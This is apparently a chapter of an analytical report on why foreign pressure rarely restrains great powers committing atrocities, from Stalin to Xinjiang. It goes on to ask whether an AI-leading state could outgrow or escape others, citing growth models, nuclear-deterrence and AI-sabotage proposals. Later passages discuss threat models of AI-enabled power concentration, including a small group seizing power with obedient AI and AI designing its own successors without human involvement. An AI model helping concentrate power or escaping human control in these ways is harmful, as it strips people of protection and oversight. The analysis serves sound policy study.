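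The arms ban lasted longest and affected something the army wanted. A senior American defence official told the Los Angeles Times that arms sales had made up 60 to 70 per cent of the relationship before 1989. China turned to Russia, which began delivering advanced fighter jets in 1992.

China's vote at the UN also helped it recover diplomatically. In November 1990 it could have vetoed the Security Council resolution authorising force against Iraq, but it abstained. Bush received China's foreign minister at the White House the next day.

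The United States made one more serious attempt in 1993, when President Bill Clinton said that China would lose its most-favoured-nation status the following year unless its human rights record improved significantly. China did not make the progress he demanded, but he renewed the status anyway, as *Engaging a State that Resists Sanctions Pressure* recounts. American companies had lobbied hard for the renewal. By 2015 the United States was importing $482 billion of Chinese goods a year, about a fifth of all its goods imports.

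### Europe and the second Chechen war

In autumn 1999, Russia invaded the breakaway republic of Chechnya for the second time. Its forces bombed the capital, Grozny, and shot civilians during searches, including at least 60 people in the suburb of Novye Aldi in February 2000. Chechen fighters also took hostages and killed civilians. Estimates of civilian deaths in this war reach about 25,000, and up to 5,000 others disappeared, many after Russian forces arrested them.

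Russia tried to keep reporters out, but refugees, journalists and human rights groups soon made the abuses known. The strongest official criticism came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that Russia had joined in 1996. The assembly consists of national parliamentarians and cannot impose economic sanctions. In January 2000 it voted against suspending Russia's delegation. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Moscow had just warned that any European Union sanctions could hurt the EU more than Russia.

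In April 2000 the assembly took away the Russian delegates' votes and asked the Council's member governments to begin suspending Russia unless it made "substantial, accelerating and demonstrable progress". The Russians walked out. Blocker (2000), in *Europe*, reported that officials thought the governments were unlikely to act, because of "realpolitik".

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained in *Conflict in the Chechen Republic* (June 2000) that member governments had neither condemned Russia's campaign nor seriously considered what it meant for Russia's membership. None had taken Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, although any member could have, and several had brought such cases against Greece in 1967 and Turkey in 1982.

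In January 2001 the assembly voted 88 to 20 to restore Russia's voting rights. Lord Judd, its rapporteur on Chechnya, pointed to new courts and a civilian administration, and President Vladimir Putin had promised to withdraw some troops. But Human Rights Watch had just concluded that abuses had not lessened (RFE/RL, 2001). Judd said the alternative was "to sit with our arms crossed and do nothing", according to IWPR's *Lord Judd 'Disagreeably Surprised'*.

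Russia lost its votes in one assembly for nine months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Putin supported the American war in Afghanistan, and Western leaders became more willing to treat Chechnya as part of a common fight against terrorism.

Chechen families later took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which no government had done over Chechnya, and won more than 200 cases. Russia usually paid the compensation but rarely prosecuted anyone. Large-scale killing declined in the 2000s as Russia won the war and handed control to a loyal Chechen family, the Kadyrovs, whose forces went on torturing and abducting people. The Council of Europe expelled Russia only in March 2022, for invading Ukraine.

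### How outsiders learned about the Xinjiang camps

About 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, live in Xinjiang, in north-western China. From 2017 the authorities locked up large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims without trial. Nobody outside the government has a full count, but many estimates are around one million. The documented abuses are mainly mass detention, torture, forced labour and coercive birth control. People died in custody, but researchers have not found evidence of organised mass killing like Stalin's.

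Researchers first found the camps through construction tenders, former detainees and satellite images, which showed new compounds with high walls and watchtowers. By September 2020 an Australian research institute had identified more than 380 suspected detention sites.

Leaked files then showed that the buildings were used to detain people. An internal manual published in 2019 contained orders for staff to lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes and keep the camps secret. A list from Karakax county recorded the reasons for holding particular people, such as wearing a veil, applying for a passport or having too many children. A much larger leak of police files in 2022 included instructions to shoot people who tried to escape and thousands of photographs of detainees.

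China denied in August 2018 that it ran re-education camps. That October it began calling them vocational training centres, where it said people influenced by extremism learned Mandarin, law and job skills. It says the centres were a lawful response to terrorism. Uyghur attackers had killed 31 people at Kunming railway station in March 2014 and 39 at a market in Xinjiang's capital, Ürümqi, that May. China also says that its labour programmes are voluntary and reduce poverty, and that its birth rules now apply equally to all ethnic groups. It does not explain why people were confined for having a passport.

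### The vote in the Human Rights Council

The UN human rights office published its report on Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, minutes before High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet left office. It found credible evidence of torture and sexual violence in the detention centres, and concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity." The report did not accuse China of genocide. The US government had made that accusation in January 2021, and a private tribunal in London reached the same conclusion later that year because of measures to prevent births.

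Western governments then asked the UN Human Rights Council only to debate the report. On 6 October 2022 the council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Several countries with large Muslim populations, including Indonesia and Pakistan, voted against the debate (GMA News, *UN Human Rights Council rejects holding Xinjiang debate*, 2022). Ukraine, which had abstained, later said it supported the motion.

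China has no veto in the UN Human Rights Council, so it had to win votes to block the debate. Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022) quotes its ambassador, Chen Xu, warning that "any other developing country could be targeted" next. Some members may have opposed the debate because they feared this, whatever they thought of the camps. Others probably feared losing Chinese investment, according to RFE/RL's *West Rebuked In UN Rights Council Vote To Debate China's Treatment* (2022). Human Rights Watch (2022) found the narrow margin encouraging because it showed that more governments were willing to criticise China, but 30 of the 47 members had declined to support even a discussion.

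### Sanctions and the ban on forced-labour goods

The United States restricted exports to Chinese surveillance companies and Xinjiang police agencies in October 2019. In July 2020 it sanctioned Xinjiang's Communist Party chief, Chen Quanguo. The EU, Britain and Canada joined in March 2021, sanctioning a few officials and one organisation but not Chen. The EU had not sanctioned China over human rights since 1989.

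China retaliated within hours against European politicians and researchers. The European Parliament then refused to consider an investment agreement that the EU had spent seven years negotiating. China therefore lost more from the quarrel than from the sanctions, though European companies also missed out on better access to the Chinese market.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, is the strongest measure any government has taken over Xinjiang. US customs officers must presume that anything made even partly in the region involved forced labour, unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence that it did not. The law also covers companies elsewhere in China that the US government has listed for using transferred workers or materials from Xinjiang. Without such a presumption, a government has to prove that a particular shipment involved forced labour,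 which is almost impossible when inspectors cannot speak freely to the workers.

Companies can comply with the law without changing anything in Xinjiang. Suppose a firm makes 70 tonnes of silicon for solar panels in Xinjiang and 30 tonnes elsewhere, and its American customers need 30 tonnes. It can send them the 30 tonnes from elsewhere and sell the Xinjiang silicon in other markets. The law would have more effect if other rich countries had similar rules. The EU has adopted a ban on products of forced labour, but it applies only from December 2027 and does not presume that goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour.

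### What has changed in Xinjiang

The government announced in December 2019 that everyone in the training centres had "graduated". Journalists and researchers later found that some camps had closed or lost their watchtowers and barbed wire. Foreign exposure may have hastened this, since the announcement came weeks after the first big leaks. But the authorities had also built large new prisons, and courts had sentenced many Uyghurs to long terms. According to official figures, prosecutors charged more than 500,000 people in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2021. In August 2024 the UN human rights office said that many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in place.

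Newer evidence suggests that shorter detentions have partly replaced the camps. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an American campaign group, has published testimony from Zhang, a police witness. He estimated that the authorities had put a quarter of the adults in his area in camps. From early 2023, he said, they detained people for up to 15 days in deliberately harsh conditions for not taking part in labour transfers. His account covers one area, and outsiders cannot easily check it, but it would explain how officials could keep people obedient with fewer camps.

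The labour transfer programme has grown. Under it, officials move rural people into farm and factory jobs, often far from home. Zhang described supervising transfers to the cotton fields between 2018 and 2020, with armed escorts, ten-hour days and confiscated identity cards. Zenz (2024) found in *Forced Labor in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region* that the programme was still expanding after the American import law took effect. Zenz (2025) estimated in *Forced Labor in Xinjiang and Central Asia* that more than two million people were at direct risk of forced labour.

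Transfers reached a record high in 2025. The foundation gives a figure of 3.4 million, while IANS's *China's uyghur labour transfers hit record high despite US restrictions* cites a report of 3 million. Both figures count transfers rather than people, so the number of workers is lower if some moved more than once. Most of this evidence comes from Adrian Zenz and the foundation, which employs him. However, he relies heavily on Chinese government documents, which record the programme's growth but describe it as voluntary. Some people may well want the jobs, but it is hard to tell who they are when refusing can lead to detention.

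The import law has not led China to end the programme, though transfers might have grown faster without it. As in Leopold's Congo, the authorities' use of people's labour did not protect those people, because they could not safely refuse to work.

Coercive birth control also had a large effect. In 2017 Xinjiang stopped letting minorities have more children than Han Chinese, and officials began punishing violations more severely. Sterilisations and fittings of contraceptive devices rose sharply in Uyghur areas. The region's birth rate fell from about 16 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8 in 2019, while the national rate fell only from about 12 to 10. China attributes Xinjiang's fall to later marriage, better education and the decline of religious extremism. These may have contributed, but they do not usually halve a birth rate in two years. Xinjiang's rate was lower still in 2021, and there is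 no good evidence that foreign criticism made officials relax their methods.

### Four explanations for weak responses

Outsiders may hold back because a great power has nuclear weapons, a large market or influence over diplomatic votes, or because they want something else from it more than they want the killing to stop.

| Case | Nuclear weapons | Market | Diplomatic votes | Rival priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
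| Soviet Union, 1937–38 | No | Small for the US | Permanent seat on the League of Nations Council | Help against Germany |
| China, 1989–94 | Yes | Small but growing fast | Security Council veto | Help against the Soviet Union, then over Iraq |
| Russia, 1999–2001 | Yes | Modest, but important for energy | Security Council veto | Stability, then terrorism |
| China since 2017 | Yes | Very large | Security Council veto and many supporters | Trade, climate and the war in Ukraine |

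Nuclear weapons explain why nobody considered invading China or Russia. But they cannot be the only reason for weak responses, because Stalin had none in 1937. They also do little to explain why governments avoided milder steps that carried almost no risk of nuclear war, such as taking Russia to court over Chechnya or debating a report on Xinjiang.

Market size fits the vote on Xinjiang better. OpenGlobalRights' *The Human Rights Council's failure to protect Uyghurs in China* argues that China turns its economic power into political influence at the Council. Suppose a government sells China $2 billion of goods a year and sees a 10 per cent chance that voting for a debate would cost it a quarter of those sales. Its expected loss of sales is 0.1 × 0.25 × $2 billion = $50 million. Its vote might also achieve nothing. Even if one of the 19 opponents had switched sides, the motion would have failed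 on an 18–18 tie.

But the United States eased its Tiananmen sanctions when it bought little from China, and passed its toughest law over Xinjiang when it bought much more. By then it saw China as its main rival, so weakening Chinese industry also served its other aims. A large market therefore seems to deter smaller governments, and companies that depend on it, more reliably than a rival great power.

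The effect of votes is harder to separate from that of markets, because China can use its trade and loans to win votes. The clearest sign that votes matter in themselves is that Bush met the Chinese foreign minister in 1990, just after the United States had needed China not to use its veto.

Other governments had a rival priority in all four cases, which makes this explanation the best fit but also the hardest to test. Almost anything they preferred to confronting the perpetrator can count as a rival priority. A fair test would need a great power from which other governments wanted nothing, and these cases do not include one.

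In the Soviet case, outsiders also did not know how many people Stalin was shooting. His secrecy suggests he thought publicity would do some harm. Ignorance was a much weaker excuse in the case of Xinjiang, because the UN's human rights office had published its findings before the vote.

### Why the killing declined

Stalin stopped the mass executions on 17 November 1938, though no foreign government had demanded it. He gave "local excesses" as his reason, according to Gregory, and blamed the head of the secret police, Nikolai Yezhov. According to a history published by the Hoover Institution, the resolution ending the executions never questioned the need for the purge and even included a complaint that the police had failed to expose all the spies. Recorded executions fell from 328,618 in 1938 to 2,552 in 1939.

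If outsiders affected the Terror, they probably made it worse. Stalin expected a war with Germany or Japan, and this fear helped him justify killing people he thought might support an invader. The secret police still killed on his orders, shooting nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners in spring 1940. Mass repression declined for good after he died in 1953. His successors had lived in fear of him, and they weakened the secret police partly to protect themselves.

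Killing in China also declined after a change of ruler. Mao Zedong's campaigns against landlords and supposed counter-revolutionaries killed a million or more people in the early 1950s, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 may have killed another million. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing during it to seek China's help against the Soviet Union, without making an end to the violence a condition. The killing fell sharply after Mao died in 1976 and leaders he had purged, such as Deng Xiaoping, returned to power. Deng needed order for the economy to grow, but he also sent the army into Beijing in 1989.

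China has not shot protesters in Beijing on that scale since. Leaders who wanted foreign investment had a reason to avoid another massacre, so outsiders may deserve some credit. But the government also trained and equipped riot police, and it now usually arrests organisers before a protest can grow.

Outsiders may have had a little more influence on judicial executions. The Dui Hua Foundation, an American group that advocates for Chinese prisoners, estimates that these fell from about 12,000 in 2002 to 2,400 in 2013. European governments had brought up the death penalty in regular talks with China, and the 2008 Beijing Olympics gave officials a reason to care about their image. But the main change was a 2007 rule requiring China's highest court to approve every death sentence. It followed public anger within China over the conviction of innocent people.

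## Would a country with advanced AI still need anything from abroad?

No country can currently build advanced AI using only its own suppliers. The table draws mainly on *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

| What AI needs | Who mostly supplies it |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker |
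| The most advanced chips | TSMC in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Two South Korean companies and one American |
| Photoresists, the light-sensitive materials used in printing circuits | Japan, about 90% |
| Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics | China |
| Helium for cooling and chipmaking | The United States and Qatar |

The United States designs many of the best chips but makes few of them. TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories in Arizona, yet CFR expects the American share of leading chip production to reach only about 28 per cent by 2032. Shortages of simpler goods can also stop production. In May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it lacked rare-earth magnets, soon after China began requiring licences to export them.

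China has different weaknesses. It generates twice as much electricity as the United States, but imports about 70 per cent of its oil. It also relies on foreign customers, and in 2025 it exported about $1.2 trillion more in goods than it imported.

### China's attempt to do without foreign chips

American export controls have given China a strong reason to make its own chips. CFR reports that leading-edge chips were still China's main shortage in 2026, and that this shortage had slowed its training of the largest AI models. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but they have to print each layer in several steps, which costs more and spoils more chips.

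Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters also reported that China was making chipmakers buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies.

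Stockpiles have helped China in the meantime. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's main AI chips and found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, although export controls were meant to stop Huawei from getting such parts.

### What isolation would cost

Economists usually find that a large economy could survive without trade at a modest long-run cost. In 2018 Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare reviewed estimates for the United States, where imports make up about 8 per cent of spending, and found that trade was worth between 2 and 8 per cent of national income. A common formula shows why the range is so wide:

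**loss from isolation = 1 − (share of spending on domestic goods)^(1/ε)**

The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch to domestic goods when imports become more expensive. If Americans spend 92 per cent of their money on domestic goods, losing all foreign trade would cost them 1.7 per cent of their income if ε is 5, and 8 per cent if ε is 1. The Minneapolis Fed's *Richer economic models imply much larger welfare gains from international trade* reports that, compared with simple models, more realistic ones imply a lower elasticity and gains from trade about 50 per cent larger.

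The United States nearly cut itself off from foreign trade between December 1807 and March 1809, when it banned its own ships from trading abroad. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin 2005) estimates that the ban cost about 5 per cent of national income, at a time when trade was worth about 13 per cent. The loss was smaller than the trade share because some trade continued and American producers began making goods that people had previously imported. An economy of farms and workshops could presumably replace imports more easily than one that needs EUV machines to make advanced chips.

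Losses are larger at first because factories and workers need time to adjust. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) finds that when tariffs raise the cost of imports by 1 per cent, imports fall by about 0.8 per cent in the short run and 2 per cent in the long run, and that the full change takes seven to ten years. *Recovering Credible Trade Elasticities from Incredible Trade Reforms*, which studies American imports from China and Vietnam, estimates much larger falls of about 3 and 14 per cent, but also finds that adjustment takes years.

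*The economic costs of supply chain decoupling* (Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier, 2025) estimates that splitting supply chains between rival blocs costs about five times as much in the short run as in the long run. The paper does not study complete American isolation, but if the same ratio applied, a long-run loss of 2 per cent would imply a short-run loss of about 10 per cent.

Averages are also a poor measure of how much a country depends on the few imports that nothing can replace. Losing these imports does damage out of proportion to their small share of trade, according to *Unveiling the hidden costs of critical dependencies* (Attinasi, Boeckelmann and colleagues, 2025). A country that spends very little on photoresists might still have to close its chip factories if it could no longer get them.

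The smaller side usually loses more from a break in trade. *Cutting through the Value Chain* estimates that separating Russia from the United States and its allies would permanently reduce Russian income by 9.7 per cent and theirs by 0.2 per cent. A country that became much larger than its trading partners would therefore lose less from isolation, provided it could make the few essentials itself.

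### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI might let one country or bloc reach that position without conquering anyone. Economies normally grow by a roughly steady percentage, so two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce still more output, so its growth rate would rise as its economy grew.

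Davidson represents this with the equation:

**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)**

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, and t is time. The economy's growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times its current size, so the larger of two economies always grows faster. The table uses invented figures, with k at 0.001 and two blocs that start at 60 and 40.

| Periods elapsed | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
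|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The larger bloc gains only 9 percentage points in the first ten periods and another 17 in the next five, so rivals might not notice the danger until late. The equation cannot hold forever, because the larger bloc's output would become infinite before period 17. Davidson expects growth to stop speeding up once technology reaches its limits, but he thinks output might be doubling within weeks by then. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

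Trade makes it harder for a single country to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the rest traded freely with one another, their larger bloc would outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to pull ahead. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. But no single ruler controls the alliance, and the Netherlands or Japan could still refuse to supply a partner whose conduct they found intolerable.

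A country with more than half of world output might still lack essential goods. Davidson accepts that no country could make advanced chips alone without a large initial loss. He imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leading country's share of world output unchanged. The leading country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use its ability to survive without trade to bargain for terms that preserved its lead.

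The result depends heavily on both blocs losing the same share of their output. In the invented example, if output fell to a third in both, they would stand at 20 and 13, and the larger bloc would still pull ahead. But if the larger bloc relied more on imported parts and fell to 20 while the other fell only to 27, it would become the smaller bloc and, by the same equation, fall further behind. Control of a few essential parts could therefore matter more than total output, at least until the bloc that lacked them learned to make them.

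Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that technology can be copied. The leader has to make each discovery, while others can imitate it, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. A rival can hire people who know how a system works, steal its design, train its own AI on the system's answers or take apart an exported robot. He argues that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model gave competitors useful clues about how to build something similar.

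Companies would also spread the technology for profit. An American AI company might sell a German factory advice on building better robots with the factory's existing machines and workers. The company would earn money, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. Davidson expects much of the new industry to grow outside the leading country in this way, because most of the world's factories and workers are already in other countries.

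To prevent this, a government would have to guard its discoveries and stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. That would lower the country's income for a time to raise its future share of world output. Davidson doubts that the United States would normally do this, since companies would resist and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. He thinks a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might do so, because it could control both the government and the economy. Such a ruler would also have little need of his people, so the leader best able to escape foreign pressure might be one who already faced little pressure at home.

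Davidson also thinks an alliance might withhold technology from authoritarian countries, or that China might lead its own bloc. American controls on chip exports are an early version of withholding technology in this way.

### How quickly others catch up

AI models still seem to be copied quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models overall. An autocrat can use AI without inventing it, and no supplier can take back a model he has already downloaded.

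Countries could differ much more in economic power than in the quality of their AI models. Running a model for a whole economy takes huge numbers of chips, which a country does not get by downloading the model. Companies could also stop releasing open models, or governments could forbid it.

If growth became very fast, a country that copied the leader after only a short delay could still have a much smaller economy. Suppose a follower's output always equals the leader's output four months earlier. If the leader's output doubles every two years, the follower's economy is about 11 per cent smaller than the leader's. If the leader's output doubles every month, the leader's economy is 16 times as large as the follower's.

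### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models when a lead disappears and when it grows. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up. The model tracks gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and hardware. Some versions also track a gap in other capital, such as factories.

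Without hardware limits or a continuing head start, two equations describe the core of the model:

**change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap**

**change in use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap**

Copying and catching up make a and d negative, which shrinks the gaps. The gaps are widened by b, which measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and c, which measures how much improvements in AI encourage wider use. The gaps grow if b × c is larger than a × d. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is 0.01 and the follower catches up, but if they are both 0.3, b × c is 0.09 and the leader gets further ahead.

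If better AI speeds up the leader's research enough, its lead in quality can also widen even if it learns nothing from wider use. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. Hardware shortages can slow the leader down, but they can also protect its lead, because a richer country can afford to build more data centres than its rival.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with initial advantages lasting from three months to two years. The follower caught up in 20 to 24 per cent of the simulations, and the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on how long the advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the lead was growing but had not reached that size. To open a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

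The model shows that an extreme lead is possible under several assumptions, but these percentages do not measure how likely it is. Sytsma drew a at random from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight simulations assumed from the start that AI improvement would feed on itself. Of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 per cent made this assumption. In most of the remaining 4 per cent, the leader reinvested its higher income in hardware.

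Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One set of policies restricted the leader's access to hardware and slowed its research, and another limited how widely other countries adopted its AI. The table shows how often the strongest version of each set prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

| Policy | If AI improvement feeds on itself | If it does not |
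|---|---|---|
| Restricting hardware and research | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Limiting adoption abroad | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The follower loses leverage as the gap widens. When AI progress accelerated further AI progress, strong hardware restrictions prevented the extreme outcome about a quarter of the time if imposed early, and much less often if imposed later. Sytsma concludes that acting early can matter more than acting forcefully. So governments worried about an AI-empowered autocrat could be left with much weaker tools if they wait for proof of abuse.

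In the RAND model, leverage means power over the size of the gap between the leading country and a follower, not over how the leading country treats its people. A follower might slow the leading country's growth without saving anyone from a massacre. It might also deter a massacre by threatening a painful shortage, even if the leading country would eventually recover and pull further ahead.

The model also leaves out much that would decide whether such a threat worked. It treats all production as a single good and includes no trade in goods between the two sides, so it cannot represent a follower that controls one irreplaceable part. It assumes that the follower can impose hardware restrictions on a country five times as rich. It also assumes that AI will do what its operators intend and can replace human labour completely, although Sytsma shows that a lasting lead could still arise if AI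 replaced people only partly.

### Being large, self-sufficient or automated

A country could outgrow all its rivals and still need a foreign machine, or stop needing human workers while importing nearly everything it used.

| Example | Larger than the rest of the world combined? | Self-sufficient? | Needs human labour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States in 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Japan in the eighteenth century | No | Nearly | Yes |
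| An automated superpower that imports photoresists | Yes | No | No |
| An oil state that buys its robots and AI abroad | No | No | No |
| An automated superpower that makes everything itself | Yes | Yes | No |

The oil state is probably the most relevant example for most autocrats, who have no prospect of leading in AI. Automation would mean such a ruler no longer needed his workers, but he would depend more on whoever sold him chips, spare parts and software. In the earlier formula, d would fall to zero while F, his possible losses of foreign money, goods and arms, would rise. With the numbers used there, a ruler who needed only foreigners expected to lose 1.5 from a killing that gained him 3. If dependence on imported robots raised F from 2 to 6, his expected loss would be 0.5 × (0 + 6 + 1) = 3.5, which is more than his gain and so enough to deter him.

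That calculation uses a 50 per cent chance that his suppliers would act. If they cared as little about his conduct as China has about North Korea's, and he put the chance at 10 per cent, his expected loss would be only 0.7.

A ruler who only wants to control his people might also need much less from abroad than a country competing to build the best AI. Recognising faces, reading messages and guiding patrol robots do not require the newest chips. Chips also last for years, so a government could stockpile them while relations were good, as with drone parts, and keep using them long after suppliers had cut it off.

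## Could other states still restrain a self-sufficient AI power?

Foreigners could still kill or overthrow a ruler who needed neither his own people nor foreign goods. Foreign armies ended mass killing in East Pakistan, Cambodia and Uganda, but none of the governments they fought had nuclear weapons. A country that could build advanced AI alone would probably have nuclear weapons or be able to make them.

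### How AI might weaken nuclear deterrence

A state with a second-strike capability can deter a nuclear attack because enough of its weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of the state's weapons at once, stop its leaders from ordering a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survived. AI might help with all three. But Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they doubt AI will soon make such an attack safe.

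Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar images of the sea's surface, but the oceans are vast and seawater blocks radar. A navy can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers to mislead pursuers. One surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks. AI could search satellite images for the trucks much faster than people can, but the two countries can hide them under netting, build dummies or drive them faster.

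Suppose a country keeps 100 launchers in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A breakthrough that exposed every launcher would raise the attacker's odds sharply, while a good method of hiding one launcher might save many. Some American planners think that destroying most of an enemy's weapons would still be worthwhile, because it could mean losing two cities instead of twenty.

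Missile defences have less than half an hour to tell real warheads from decoys and hit the real ones. According to Winter-Levy, the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Cyberattacks are harder to assess. They might delay a launch order, but an attacker cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

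Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large AI lead could overcome these obstacles by making weapons cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would spend only a tenth as much. Pimpale suggests that by the mid-2030s the leading country might afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and enough radar satellites to search the oceans for submarine wakes.

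His prices are illustrative, and his forecast holds only if rivals stay well behind in AI. Better AI could also help those rivals hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may make military deception more effective and so preserve deterrence.

These arguments all concern weapons and defences that nobody has used in a nuclear war, but there is some evidence about how states behave when one is much stronger. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Together with South Korea, it now has about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet it has struggled to make North Korea's leaders give way on anything they care about. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI might advance too quickly for other states to adapt, which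 could leave their weapons vulnerable for a time.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Other states might try to stop a country from gaining such a lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from trying to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that saw a rival getting close would threaten to disable the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and finally by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas this strategy relies on the threat of disabling the project before its owner can use it.

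Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats are practical because data centres are enormous, give off too much heat to put underground easily and rely on fragile supply chains. They would see a clear reason to intervene if AI systems were designing their own successors without human involvement.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states could agree on when to act. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and a government might conceal its most important work. It could also rebuild a bombed data centre or move training elsewhere. And sabotage could start a war. In 2018 the United States indicated that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might not dare to attack an American AI project.

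Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, made by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose the project is worth 10 and sabotage would succeed 70 per cent of the time. Stopping leaves the state with nothing, while continuing is worth 3 on average. The threat of sabotage would then make the state stop only if continuing also risked further harm worth more than 3 on average, or if the rival offered something in return for stopping.

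Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack one another with or without agreed rules. They think repeated sabotage could at least slow a determined rival and force it to spend heavily on protection. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if protection made AI projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

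Two proposals from RAND researchers focus more on withstanding a rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country's AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain from striking first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours combining resilience with mutual restraint.

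No state is known to have deterred another's AI project in this way. The closest evidence comes from Iran's nuclear programme. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The sabotage delayed the programme, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued. Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation.

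### Would anyone take these risks for another country's people?

A deterrent against conquest does little to help people whose own government is killing them. It may even protect that government, because outsiders would hesitate to overthrow a ruler who might use nuclear weapons to save himself.

A state will risk nuclear war only up to a certain point:

**highest acceptable risk of war = value of what it protects / cost of nuclear war**

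Suppose a government rates the harm of nuclear war at 10,000, the value of its own survival at 5,000 and the value of stopping a massacre abroad at 10. It would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of war to avoid conquest, but only a 0.1 per cent risk to stop the massacre. A ruler who understood this would not believe a nuclear threat made on behalf of his subjects. Carrying out the threat would also kill many of the people it was supposed to save.

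Hungary in 1956 fits this argument. Soviet troops crushed an uprising there and killed about 2,500 Hungarians. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but President Dwight Eisenhower did not intervene, partly because he feared a wider war.

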